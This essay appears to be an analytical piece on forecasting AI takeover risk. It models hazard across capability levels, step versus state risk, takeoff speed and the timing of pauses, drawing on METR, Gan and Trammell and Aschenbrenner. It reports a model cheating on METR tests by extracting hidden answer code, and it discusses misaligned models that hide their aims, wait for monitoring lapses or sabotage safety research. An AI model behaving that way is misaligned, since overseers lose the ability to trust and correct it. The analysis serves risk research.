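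The results had already become fragile. METR (2026) reported in March that analysis choices mattered more as models neared the limit of what the task suite could measure, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. The problem in June was that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when METR (2026) tested it. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, in one case extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

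METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

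Longer tasks extend the scale, but a harder problem is that a model can be far ahead in coding and well behind in judgement, and a takeover might require both. If so, a curve drawn against coding horizons would overstate today's risk and understate how fast risk could rise if judgement caught up. The scale may also not be extended any further in hours. One reply to the *bigger boat* post argued that building tasks and timing people on them gets exponentially harder as the tasks get longer, and that many replacement measures won't use human hours at all.

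### From capability to months

To put dates on the risk, a forecaster has to convert hazard per unit of capability into hazard per month. Let v be the speed of capability growth, in units per month.

1. In a short time d, capability rises by v × d units.
2. Each unit carries a hazard of b(c), so the hazard in that time is b(c) × v × d.
3. Dividing by d gives the hazard rate: h = b(c) × v.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each index point carries a hazard of 0.01 and that AI gains 1.25 points a month, so the hazard is 0.0125 a month. AI gains 30 points in 24 months, which makes H 0.3 and the risk 26 percent. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, the hazard rises to about 0.024 a month, but AI gains the same 30 points in under 13 months, so the risk is still 26 percent. On the incremental reading, faster progress brings the risk sooner but does not change the total, unless something else,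 such as safety research, changes with the speed of progress.

The factor of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It is the estimated rise since October 2025 in the rate at which Anthropic's models improve on the company's own version of Epoch's index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to help from AI, so v itself depends on c.

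Measuring progress in index points may also overstate its speed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with data on real research work inside OpenAI. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If the danger depends on real research ability, a forecaster who takes v from benchmarks and b from intuitions about real ability will overestimate the hazard, because v and b are then on different scales.

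### The risk cap and the 40 percent

In the AI Futures Project's worked example, regulation cuts the risk of takeover from 75 to about 40 percent, or roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. The project doesn't show how it converted between the total and monthly figures, but they are consistent if takeoff still lasts 18 months under regulation.

A cap on risk slows down companies that would otherwise exceed it. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and a regulator who used that whole year would stretch the takeoff period to 30 months.

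| Length of takeoff period | Risk at 1% a month per company | Monthly rate per company that gives 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42% | 0.95% |
| 24 months | 51% | 0.71% |
| 30 months | 59% | 0.57% |

There is also an error in the other direction. The project's summary gives "less than 1% existential risk per month" as an example of a rule, which makes 1 percent a maximum, but the worked example treats it as an average, with a higher maximum. If 1 percent is a strict maximum, and each company incurs 0.2 percent a month for the first 12 months and 1 percent for the last six, the total risk is only 22 percent. The cap therefore doesn't imply the 40 percent. The project starts from a judgement that regulation could reduce the risk to 40 percent while the United States stays ahead, and works back to a monthly figure.

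The division by three also assumes that each company contributes a separate hazard, which fits the incremental reading but not the threshold reading, under which the companies' risks overlap.

Slowing down wouldn't by itself reduce a risk that depends only on the capability gained. The cut from 75 to 40 percent therefore has to come from a lower hazard per unit of capability. The project expects the cap to lower the hazard by changing what companies do. For example, a company under a cap has a reason to use safer but less efficient algorithms, or to withdraw a model it catches trying to align its successor to itself.

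By the conversion formula, a company may advance no faster than the cap divided by b(c), so the speed limit is lowest at the capability levels where b(c) is highest. This is why the project prefers a cap on risk to a fixed allocation of computing power, which would add most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels, where slowing down helps least. The project calls its own cap of one percent a month "enormously high" and compares it with the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for catastrophic aircraft failures, one in a billion per flight-hour, which is about 14,000 times lower.

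### Gan's curve

The project gives one total risk for the whole takeoff period, and Gan spreads it across capability levels. In his scenario, the hazard per unit of capability at full speed grows exponentially along the index and is nine times as high at 1 as at 0. It triples over each half of the range, so three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the upper half. He scales the hazard so that the total risk matches the project's 75 percent.

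The speed of progress depends on a separate set of assumptions. Computing power doubles every six months, research speed grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, and AI at the top of the range does research ten times as fast as AI at the bottom with the same resources. Together these make progress 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. AI takes 15.1 months to reach the midpoint of the range and three more to cross the upper half, which carries three quarters of the hazard.

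The table follows from Gan's formulas. The last column keeps his curve and the 18 months but has capability rise evenly, assuming that the hazard depends only on capability gained.

| Month | Capability index | Risk so far, Gan's path | Risk so far, even pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 4% | 17% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 15% | 44% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 29% | 60% |
| 17 | 0.75 | 52% | 70% |
| 18 | 1 | 75% | 75% |

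On Gan's path the monthly hazard rises roughly 255-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20. The hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. If it stayed at 1.20 for a whole month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent. Under the conversion formula, the growth is a factor of 9 from the risk curve multiplied by a factor of 28 from the speed of AI improvement. The danger is therefore concentrated at the end mostly because Gan expects AI progress to accelerate. The same risk curve without that acceleration would give a much flatter hazard.

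Gan assigns half of the hazard to operating the current AI model and half to advancing to a stronger one, rather than adopting the pure incremental reading. In his model, a halt therefore removes only half of the hazard at first. His curve also assumes that a company does safety research at its usual rate, which reduces the hazard. Without any safety research, the final hazard would be 5.6 a month.

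Gan sets his own cap on the hazard at 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. At full speed, the hazard passes this cap in month 13. The cap only weakly limits total risk, since Gan calculates that a hazard held at the cap throughout a 30-month takeoff would add up to a 77 percent risk, slightly more than at full speed. The risks in his simulations of capped development are far lower because the hazard is well below the cap most of the time.

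### What could pin the curve down

Gan describes the magnitudes in his scenario as "judgments, not estimates", but some of them could become estimates. Speed is the easiest to estimate because METR and Epoch already measure versions of it, though these measurements have the problems of scale described above. The length of the takeoff will become measurable once AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone, but a forecast of it will be much less useful by then.

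The hazard per unit is harder to test because no AI takeover has happened. Years without one are a weak test of a risk curve, just as they are of a dated forecast. Those years also cover only capability levels below the Automated Coder, and Gan's curve doesn't cover those levels.

Smaller failures are more informative than catastrophes because they already occur. Testers could plot the rate at which models cheat, deceive or evade controls against capability. METR detected at least some of this behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol, at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. But METR believes that test prompts also affect how often models cheat, so the curve would partly reflect the tests. Estimating takeover risk from it would also require assuming how often a model that cheats on a coding task would try to seize control and succeed, which no experiment has measured.

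Time spent at one level could help to distinguish the two readings. One option in the AI Futures Project's proposal would make companies wait about nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. Each model would build up a record of ordinary use before it helped to build stronger ones. On the threshold reading, an uneventful record suggests that the level is safe. The record would be weak evidence if a misaligned model could wait, since it might behave well until it had a good chance of winning.

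That leaves expert judgement, which the project's cap would rely on. The project proposes that several outside assessors, each with the same access as a company's employees, estimate the risk the company will incur over a coming period, and that the government take a weighted average of their estimates. The assessors have to look ahead because nobody can correct the estimate after an irreversible failure. The project points out that METR's completed risk assessment gives no probabilities.

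The height of the curve depends almost entirely on whose judgement a forecaster accepts. Gan notes that in 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent. If that 25 percent applied to the takeoff period, his final hazard would fall from 1.20 to about 0.25 a month, and a total risk of 10 percent would lower it to 0.09.

Gan chose the shape of the hazard curve himself, and it determines how late the danger comes. His curve puts almost half of the cumulative hazard in the last month of the takeoff period. A flat curve, with the same hazard for every unit, would put a quarter there, and a steeper one, with nine tenths of the hazard in the upper half of the range, would put two thirds there. All three are compatible with a 75 percent total, but a regulator who believed the steepest could let development run at full speed for longer before stepping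 in, and would have far less time to recover from a mistake about how far up the scale AI was.

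## Risk from each advance and risk from each month of operation

Gan divides the hazard into the risk from operating the current AI model and the risk from advancing to a stronger one. The distinction comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk grows with the time the world spends in a particular condition. For example, a major asteroid impact is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, sometimes called a transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, and moving more slowly doesn't in itself change it.

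For AI, Gan uses "state hazard" for the risk that builds up month by month while a model of a given capability exists. His "step hazard" comes from creating a more capable model that nobody has had a chance to study, so it grows with the amount of capability gained. He compares the two to climbing a mountain, where each day spent high up and each stretch climbed are dangerous. The incremental reading of a risk curve treats all the danger as step risk. On the threshold reading, AI that has passed the dangerous level without an immediate takeover poses a state risk.

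### A model that waits, a model that spreads, a model withdrawn

A better way to tell the two kinds of risk apart than the date of the harm is to ask whether one more month at the same capability level would add to the probability of catastrophe. The date doesn't show which kind of risk caused the harm.

Suppose that training produces a misaligned model that hides its aims for two years and then takes control. If nothing people would do in those two years could stop it, all the risk came from training. This is a step risk with a long delay, and the delay belongs in F in the formula for a dated forecast. If the model is instead waiting for an opening that could come in any month, such as a lapse in monitoring, the risk is a state risk, because each month adds to it and an early shutdown would avoid the rest. If the model is waiting for a stronger successor to help it, the risk comes from the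 next advance. A forecaster who enters the same model as both a step hazard and a monthly hazard counts its risk twice.

If a rival steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the theft adds no step hazard, because nobody has trained a new model. It does raise the state hazard, because more copies are running and the thief may guard them less carefully. The original company also can no longer end the risk by switching off its own copies. A rival that trains its own model to the same level does add step hazard, but less if both companies use similar methods and the first model turned out to be aligned.

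Withdrawing an unsafe model ends its state hazard if every copy is gone, but the company has already taken the risk of training it, and training a replacement means taking that risk again. If the step hazard is 0.05 and the suspect model would add 0.01 more risk a month than a sound replacement, withdrawing and retraining lowers total risk only if the suspect model would otherwise have run for more than five months.

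### Adding the two risks

The two kinds of risk fit into one sum. The step hazards depend only on the capability gained, because speed cancels out, as it does on the incremental reading. State hazard accrues every month, so each level adds its monthly hazard times the months spent there. With the scale cut into levels, the cumulative hazard is

H = Σ h_i × t_i + Σ s_i

where h_i is the monthly state hazard at level i, t_i is the number of months spent there, and s_i is the step hazard of reaching it. The probability of catastrophe is again 1 − e^(−H).

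Suppose the step hazards in the takeoff period add up to 0.20 and the state hazard is 0.01 a month. If takeoff lasts 18 months, the total hazard H is 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38, and the risk is 31.6 percent. At half speed, takeoff lasts 36 months, H is 0.20 + 0.36 = 0.56, and the risk is 42.9 percent. The slower path is riskier if nobody learns anything useful in the extra months. Greater speed cannot reduce the risk below 18.1 percent, which is the risk from the steps alone.

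The risk added by extra months also depends on the capability level at which they occur. Suppose the 18 months consist of six at each of three levels, with monthly state hazards of 0.002, 0.008 and 0.020, which again average 0.01. A 12-month pause at the lowest level raises the risk from 31.6 to 33.2 percent, while the same pause at the highest level raises it to 46.2 percent. The AI Futures Project wants the extra time at high levels because it expects companies to use that time to lower the hazard.

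A forecast for a fixed date can show lower risk on the slower path even when that path's total risk is not lower. If the step hazard is spread evenly over the capability range, the half-speed path has accumulated a hazard of 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28 by month 18, which gives a risk of 24.4 percent, compared with 31.6 percent at full speed.

### The case for faster growth

If most of the danger is state risk, which builds up with time spent at a dangerous capability level, moving through those levels quickly reduces total risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". The paper defines catastrophe as human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, caused by any human technology, including nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as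 well as AI.

In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a simple model that has no policy in it:

1. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and it is above zero at every level.
2. Technology keeps advancing without limit and passes through each level once.
3. The time spent at a level is therefore inversely proportional to the speed of progress there. Doubling the speed across a range of levels halves the hazard accumulated in that range.
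4. If the hazard never falls towards zero, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary burst of speed makes no difference.
5. If the hazard falls fast enough, the cumulative hazard is finite and a burst of speed lowers it.

On these premises, faster growth never raises the total risk, and stopping permanently at any level makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might have been much lower then, but humanity would have to go through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

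People living through an acceleration would still see the hazard rise if the next levels were more dangerous. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest this may be an "illusion of risky growth", and add that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. A dated forecast shows the effect because acceleration can raise the risk over the next few years while lowering it over all time.

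The argument also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the technology level multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + t)², which improves only with calendar time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, which means an 86 percent risk of catastrophe. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

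### What they assume about policy

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. In their model, the hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the technology level, x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps, and β is greater than α. Better technology therefore raises the hazard if x stays the same, but society can lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and spending all the gains on safety.

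As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as a country develops. In their model, long-term survival is possible only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. Faster growth also helps here because it brings forward the time when society is willing to give up consumption for safety, and because the prospect of a richer future makes the present more worth protecting.

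In their simulation, the hazard is now about 0.1 percent a year and peaks roughly 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is 65 percent. Jumping ahead by ten years of growth raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The AI Futures Project's example cap of 1 percent a month for one company is 120 times the simulation's present hazard. A simulation of slow economic growth over centuries is therefore weak evidence of the size of the effect in an 18-month takeoff.

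Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the benefit of policy could shrink or reverse if policy is far from optimal, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that it is. They add that their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. The assumption about policy is the weakest point in applying the theory to AI, because their planner adjusts immediately, while governments would have to recognise the danger, agree on a response and enforce it within a few months.

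### When speed itself is dangerous

So far the step hazard has not depended on speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let it vary by making the monthly hazard from development proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). The time spent in a given range of capability is inversely proportional to speed, so the total hazard from crossing that range is proportional to speed raised to ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed cancels out, as in the sum above. If ζ is less than 1, faster progress lowers the total. If ζ is greater than 1, the monthly hazard is convex in speed, meaning that doubling the speed more than doubles it, so faster progress raises the total.

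A convex step hazard is plausible for AI because developers who release new models twice as fast have half the time to study each one before using it to build the next, and several unfamiliar models may be running at once. The table shows the example for three values of ζ, with a step hazard of 0.20 at normal speed and a state hazard of 0.01 a month.

| Length of takeoff | Risk if ζ = 1 | Risk if ζ = 2 | Risk if ζ = 3 |
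|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 25.2% | 38.7% | 58.9% |
| 18 months | 31.6% | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| 36 months | 42.9% | 36.9% | 33.6% |
| 72 months | 60.1% | 53.7% | 51.9% |

With ζ at 2, the safest speed is about 5 percent below normal. With ζ at 3, it is about a quarter below normal, and the risk at that speed is 29.7 percent. Very slow progress is dangerous in every column because the state hazard, the risk from each month of operation, eventually makes up most of the total risk.

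Policy can change the cutoff. Once the planner has begun sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is always above 1. This is because faster progress raises the danger at each moment, and the planner responds with stricter safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that one safety effort covers every experiment under way. That is true of testing wastewater for new viruses, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

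According to the latest version, a strictly convex hazard can make the safest growth rate finite, but this rate "remains positive" as long as any state risk exists. The business publication 2PM quotes this passage in *Strategy* (2026) and concludes that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". The passage doesn't support that conclusion, because a positive growth rate can still be slower than today's. It rules out a permanent halt as the safest option, but not a large slowdown.

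### The best date for a single dangerous step

The same comparison gives a rule for when to deploy the first superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. Gan traces the rule to Binder (2021). Let k be the yearly hazard from all other sources while deployment is delayed, and a the probability that a system deployed now would be aligned. The rule assumes that an aligned system ends all other risk, that a misaligned one causes extinction, and that the only aim is to maximise the chance of a good outcome.

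1. The chance of surviving until year t is e^(−kt), so the chance of a good outcome from deploying then is e^(−kt) × a.
2. Waiting a little longer, for a time d, multiplies the chance of survival by about 1 − k × d.
3. If a is growing at a proportional rate g, the same wait multiplies a by about 1 + g × d.
4. The chance of a good outcome therefore changes by a factor of about 1 + (g − k) × d. Waiting pays while g is greater than k, and the best date is when g has fallen to k.

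Suppose the chance of misalignment, m, shrinks at 10 percent a year. Then a, which is 1 − m, grows by 0.10 × m a year, and g is 0.10 × m/(1 − m). Setting g equal to k gives m = k/(k + 0.10). The world should therefore wait until the chance of misalignment is about 1 percent if the other risks come to 0.1 percent a year, or about 9 percent if they come to 1 percent a year. If m starts at 40 percent, the waits are about 37 and 15 years, and the chances of a good outcome are 95 and 78 percent, compared with 60 percent for deploying at once. A government that worries mainly about its own destruction in a war may use the 1 percent figure and deploy 22 years earlier than is best for humanity.

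The rule compares only the present with the next moment, so waiting can be worthwhile even when g is currently below k, if safety research will speed up later.

In the sum above, deployment is a step with a hazard of −ln a, and g is the rate at which that hazard falls. Waiting is worthwhile if each month reduces the step hazard by more than it adds to the state hazard. In the takeoff example, going at half speed adds 0.18 to the state hazard, so if the extra time reduced only the step hazard, that hazard would have to fall from 0.20 to below 0.02 for the delay to be worthwhile. Safety research could also lower the state hazard. Gan notes that in a 2026 paper by Bostrom, a later pause can be more valuable than an earlier one.

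### Whether the top level is safe

Binder's rule and the takeoff example both assume that the state risk ends once the dangerous period is over. Trammell and Aschenbrenner need only the weaker premise that the hazard eventually falls towards zero. They acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that writers have mostly asserted, without a strong defence, that the present danger is temporary (the "time of perils" hypothesis).

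An aligned AI better than top human experts could find security holes, monitor other AI systems and help to align its successors. But one company's aligned AI does not by itself reduce the risk from a misaligned model at another company or in another country. Each higher capability level would also have its own step risk, and an aligned AI would have to make those steps safe.

How much risk going slowly adds depends on how much of the state risk ends at the top level. In the takeoff example, the half-speed path reaches the top 18 months later, so from month 36 on it has spent 18 more months on the way up and 18 fewer at the top. If the state hazard is 0.01 a month on the way up and f times that at the top, the half-speed path has accumulated 0.18 × (1 − f) more hazard. The difference is 0.18 if the state risk ends completely at the top (f = 0) and 0.09 if the top is half as dangerous as the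 levels below it. If the top is just as dangerous (f = 1), both paths carry a 42.9 percent risk by month 36. If it is more dangerous, the slower path is safer from month 36 on.

The only state hazard that a forecast of catastrophe from misaligned AI should include is the hazard from AI itself. If no existing model could cause the catastrophe, that hazard is zero, and a delay does not raise the forecast probability. The delay does prolong the world's exposure to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which matters to a government deciding whether to slow AI down.

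### Whether the hazard stays constant

The hazard at a fixed capability level can change, although it is convenient to assume that it is constant. Companies can make the same model more dangerous by running more copies of it, giving it access to more systems and building better tools around it, and they can make it safer by fixing faults. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing firms whose risk depends on how far AI capability is ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a constant speed. During a pause, existing AI remains dangerous until the threshold catches up with it. If that takes 12 months and the hazard falls steadily from 0.01 a month to zero, a pause of at least 12 months adds 0.06 to the cumulative hazard.

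The average hazard can also fall when nothing about the model changes. Suppose that a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case its hazard is 0.05 a month, and is otherwise harmless. The average hazard is 0.01 a month at first. As with the dangerous level on the threshold reading, each quiet month is evidence that the model is harmless. If q is the initial chance of danger, h the hazard of a dangerous model and n the number of quiet months, the chance of danger becomes

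q × e^(−hn) / (1 − q + q × e^(−hn))

and the average hazard is h times that. After 18 quiet months the chance has fallen from 20 to 9.2 percent and the average hazard to 0.0046. After 36 months they are 4.0 percent and 0.0020.

A forecaster who treats the initial average hazard as permanent can overestimate the long-run risk severalfold. A constant hazard of 0.01 a month gives about a 70 percent risk over ten years, while the uncertain model's risk can never exceed 20 percent. The same correction reduces the added risk from going slowly, by an amount that depends on how well one model's record predicts the next model's risk. In the table, the step hazard is still 0.20 and the initial average state hazard is 0.01 a month.

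| Assumption about the state hazard | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 31.6% | 42.9% |
| Uncertain, separately for each of three successive models | 30.2% | 38.4% |
| Uncertain, with all models dangerous or all harmless | 27.8% | 31.8% |

Uncertainty also makes state risk harder to distinguish from step risk. If a dangerous model would have a hazard of 1 a month instead of 0.05, about 95 percent of its risk would fall in the first three months. Slowing down after that would add almost no risk, so a forecaster could treat this state risk as a step hazard of 0.22. A dangerous model that cannot yet act, however, has no hazard for now, so months without a catastrophe are no evidence about whether it is dangerous.

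Waiting helps if people learn something before a catastrophe and act on it, for example by withdrawing a model that testers catch being deceptive. Months without a catastrophe are not in themselves a benefit of waiting, because the world had to run the risk to learn from them. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives two reasons to limit how fast a technology scales up. A slower pace lets people learn whether the technology is harmful, and it leaves time to reduce the harms.

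A falling average hazard can also mislead researchers about its cause. METR's time-horizon data show AI agents succeeding less often on longer tasks, and some analysts have concluded from the shape of the curve that an agent's hazard of failure declines as it works through a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve cannot establish this, because the average would also fall if every task had a constant hazard and some tasks were harder than others. Demographers have known about the same problem since the 1970s. Frail people die first, which leaves a hardier population behind. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggests that the hazard within a task may rise for some models, though this depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data.

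Repeated runs help because they compare several attempts at the same task. Nobody can repeat a takeoff, so a long period without incident cannot show whether the AI has become safer or was harmless from the start. This matters when a company replaces the model. Better safety methods may carry over to the new model, but if the old one was harmless by luck, the new one may not be.

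## Defences that improve with time and defences that improve with capability

Some defences against misaligned AI need calendar time. It takes years to train a researcher or to pass and enforce a law, and nobody can hurry an experiment that follows a model's behaviour over many months. Other defences need capable AI. Nobody can study how a dangerous model behaves until one exists, and a company can't hand its safety research to AI systems until they can do it.

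If defences mostly need calendar time, the risk at a given capability level is lower the later AI reaches that level. If they mostly need capable AI, the arrival date matters less, and the forecaster has to estimate how long AI will stay near the dangerous levels before passing them.

### What extra years provide

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher calls rough, compares how much good people's efforts would do in worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It gives no probability of takeover for any of these worlds, but its list of what the later ones would have is a good account of the defences that improve with time.

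The people and money available for AI safety could grow with time. The effective altruism community, which includes many AI safety researchers and funders, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and 6 to 55 times as large by 2045, though Forethought warns that a movement can also fizzle out or drift from its aims. Money alone doesn't help much in the 2027 world, because new projects can't find and train staff in time. Understanding could also improve, since researchers have analysed some plausible dangers, such as coups carried out with AI, in depth only in the last few years. In the later scenarios, governments would also have had a decade or more to get used to weaker systems.

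Forethought also expects AI to advance more slowly through the dangerous levels if it reaches them later. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, chip designs or chip production. The faster of these feedback loops are likely to be automated first, so an early takeoff is probably fast. If each improvement is hard to find, AI also reaches each level later and takes longer to get to the next. A slow takeoff helps because many plans for preventing AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, which works badly when each model is far ahead of the last.

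A forecaster should therefore expect lower risk if the milestone arrives late, even if nobody prepares for it, because whatever delayed it would probably slow the next steps too. A law that postponed the milestone by eight years would provide the trained people and the institutions, but it wouldn't make the technical problem any harder. It might even let companies stockpile chips and advance faster afterwards.

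Longer timelines could also increase risk in some ways. Today's models learn from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to train them to act on human values, and a later kind of AI might lack this advantage. Safety researchers also have close ties to the companies now in the lead and could lose that access if governments or Chinese firms took the lead instead. Forethought still thinks it quite likely that overall takeover risk is lower on longer timelines.

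### What only capable AI provides

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once a system ready to become AGI exists. Until then, researchers have to work with weaker precursors and guess which methods will still apply. Afterwards they can run the real system under tight restrictions, probe how it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. In Bostrom's schedule, safety progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, and then close to its pace before the system existed for several years. After that it becomes very slow, because researchers have solved the easier problems. Bostrom assumes this schedule and doesn't derive it from data.

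Copies of an AI researcher would also remove the shortage of trained people. Forethought points out that once AI can do a job, a funder can pay for as many equally skilled AI workers as it likes, without recruiting. This works only if people can trust or check the output, because a misaligned AI doing safety research could sabotage the research.

The evidence so far on how much AI helps safety research is mixed. Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that current models have made safety research much more productive. METR estimates that capability research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, but its staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and designing those evaluations was safety work that required judgement. If safety research needs more judgement than capability research, AI could become dangerous before it can help much with making AI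 safe.

### Early or late, fast or slow

In an invented example, total protection S multiplies the hazard of any model by e^(−S). Calendar defences add 0.01 to S every month from now on. AI-assisted defences add 0.10 a month, but only while the world is at the dangerous levels.

| Arrival at the dangerous levels | Time spent there | Calendar protection | AI-assisted protection | Share of the hazard left at the end |
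|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1.5 years | 6 months | 0.24 | 0.60 | 43% |
| In 1.5 years | 24 months | 0.42 | 2.40 | 6% |
| In 11.5 years | 6 months | 1.44 | 0.60 | 13% |
| In 11.5 years | 24 months | 1.62 | 2.40 | 2% |

Arriving early and going slowly leaves less hazard than arriving ten years later and going fast. The order reverses if AI-assisted defences add less than 0.057 a month, because the ten extra years then reduce the hazard more than the 18 extra months do. The last column gives the hazard rate at the end of the period relative to that of an unprotected model. It excludes the state risk from the 18 extra months, which can be large.

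### Gan's stock of safety knowledge

Gan's model includes that state risk. The catastrophe in it is an irreversible loss of human control, and the hazard rate during the takeoff period is

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the monthly state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, v is the speed of progress, and S is now safety knowledge alone. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Knowledge is a stock, so what a company learns from today's model also protects people from every later one.

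Under Gan's assumptions, a company normally uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research. Half of its learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, such as what it learns from watching deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power used for safety. Moving all computing power to safety multiplies that share by 20 but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

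The model also needs a yield, the amount of knowledge gained per month. Gan fits it to the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could cut the risk of takeover from 75 to 40 percent.

1. A 75 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk is 0.511.
2. He represents the regulation as a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder, with the usual share of computing power going to safety and the total supply not growing.
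3. Waiting with the Automated Coder in operation adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, so the hazard from the rest of the takeoff has to fall from 1.386 to 0.493.
4. This is a cut to 36 percent of the original in 12 months, which requires S to grow by 0.086 a month. Each month of research therefore removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

The result depends mostly on the second step, which Gan calls a modelling assumption. The AI Futures Project expected part of the reduction to come from changes in company behaviour, which need no new knowledge. The result also depends heavily on the 40 percent. If regulation could bring the risk down only to 60 percent, the same calculation would give a yield of 3.6 percent a month.

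The fitted yield is the same at every capability level, so a month of research adds as much knowledge at the start of the takeoff as at the end. In other versions of the model, the yield rises with capability to represent defences that need capable AI.

### When waiting stops paying

Suppose a company pauses for a month partway through the takeoff and then resumes its original path. The month has a benefit and a cost:

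value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model running during the pause. The first term is the benefit because new knowledge removes roughly a fraction m of A. Step risk isn't included in w because a paused company isn't advancing. The table follows from Gan's formulas, assuming the usual share of computing power goes to safety.

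| Month of the takeoff | Hazard still ahead | Removed by a month's research | Added by a month's waiting | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.914 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of waiting turns negative at month 15.9. By month 17 the benefit of research has halved, because it has less future danger left to prevent, while the danger from the model that the company keeps running has risen 78-fold. That rise accounts for about three quarters of the fall in value. Faster learning postpones the date only slightly. If the company moves all its capability research into safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and waiting is worthwhile until month 16.7.

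A negative value at month 17 doesn't mean that a company should hurry on, because the calculation assumes that the company keeps using its newest model throughout the pause. If it went back to its month-12 model and locked the newer one away securely, the monthly hazard from waiting would fall from 0.183 to about 0.011, and a month of research would again remove more hazard than the wait added. The calculation also assumes that the danger ends at top-expert-dominating AI. If the danger continued past that point, late research would have more hazard left to remove.

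### When to pause for a year

Gan then compares 12-month pauses that start at different dates. During the pause, the company moves all its computing power for capability research to safety. Afterwards it follows its original path a year late. This takes a smaller share of its computing power than before because the total supply has grown. A pause that starts at the Automated Coder cuts the risk of losing control from 75 to 15 percent.

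He also varies two assumptions that could favour a later start. The yield may triple over the takeoff as models become more useful for research, and half of what researchers learn from the first model may no longer apply by the time AI reaches the top.

| Yield at the top, compared with the start | Knowledge that still applies at the top | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts at the best month |
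|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

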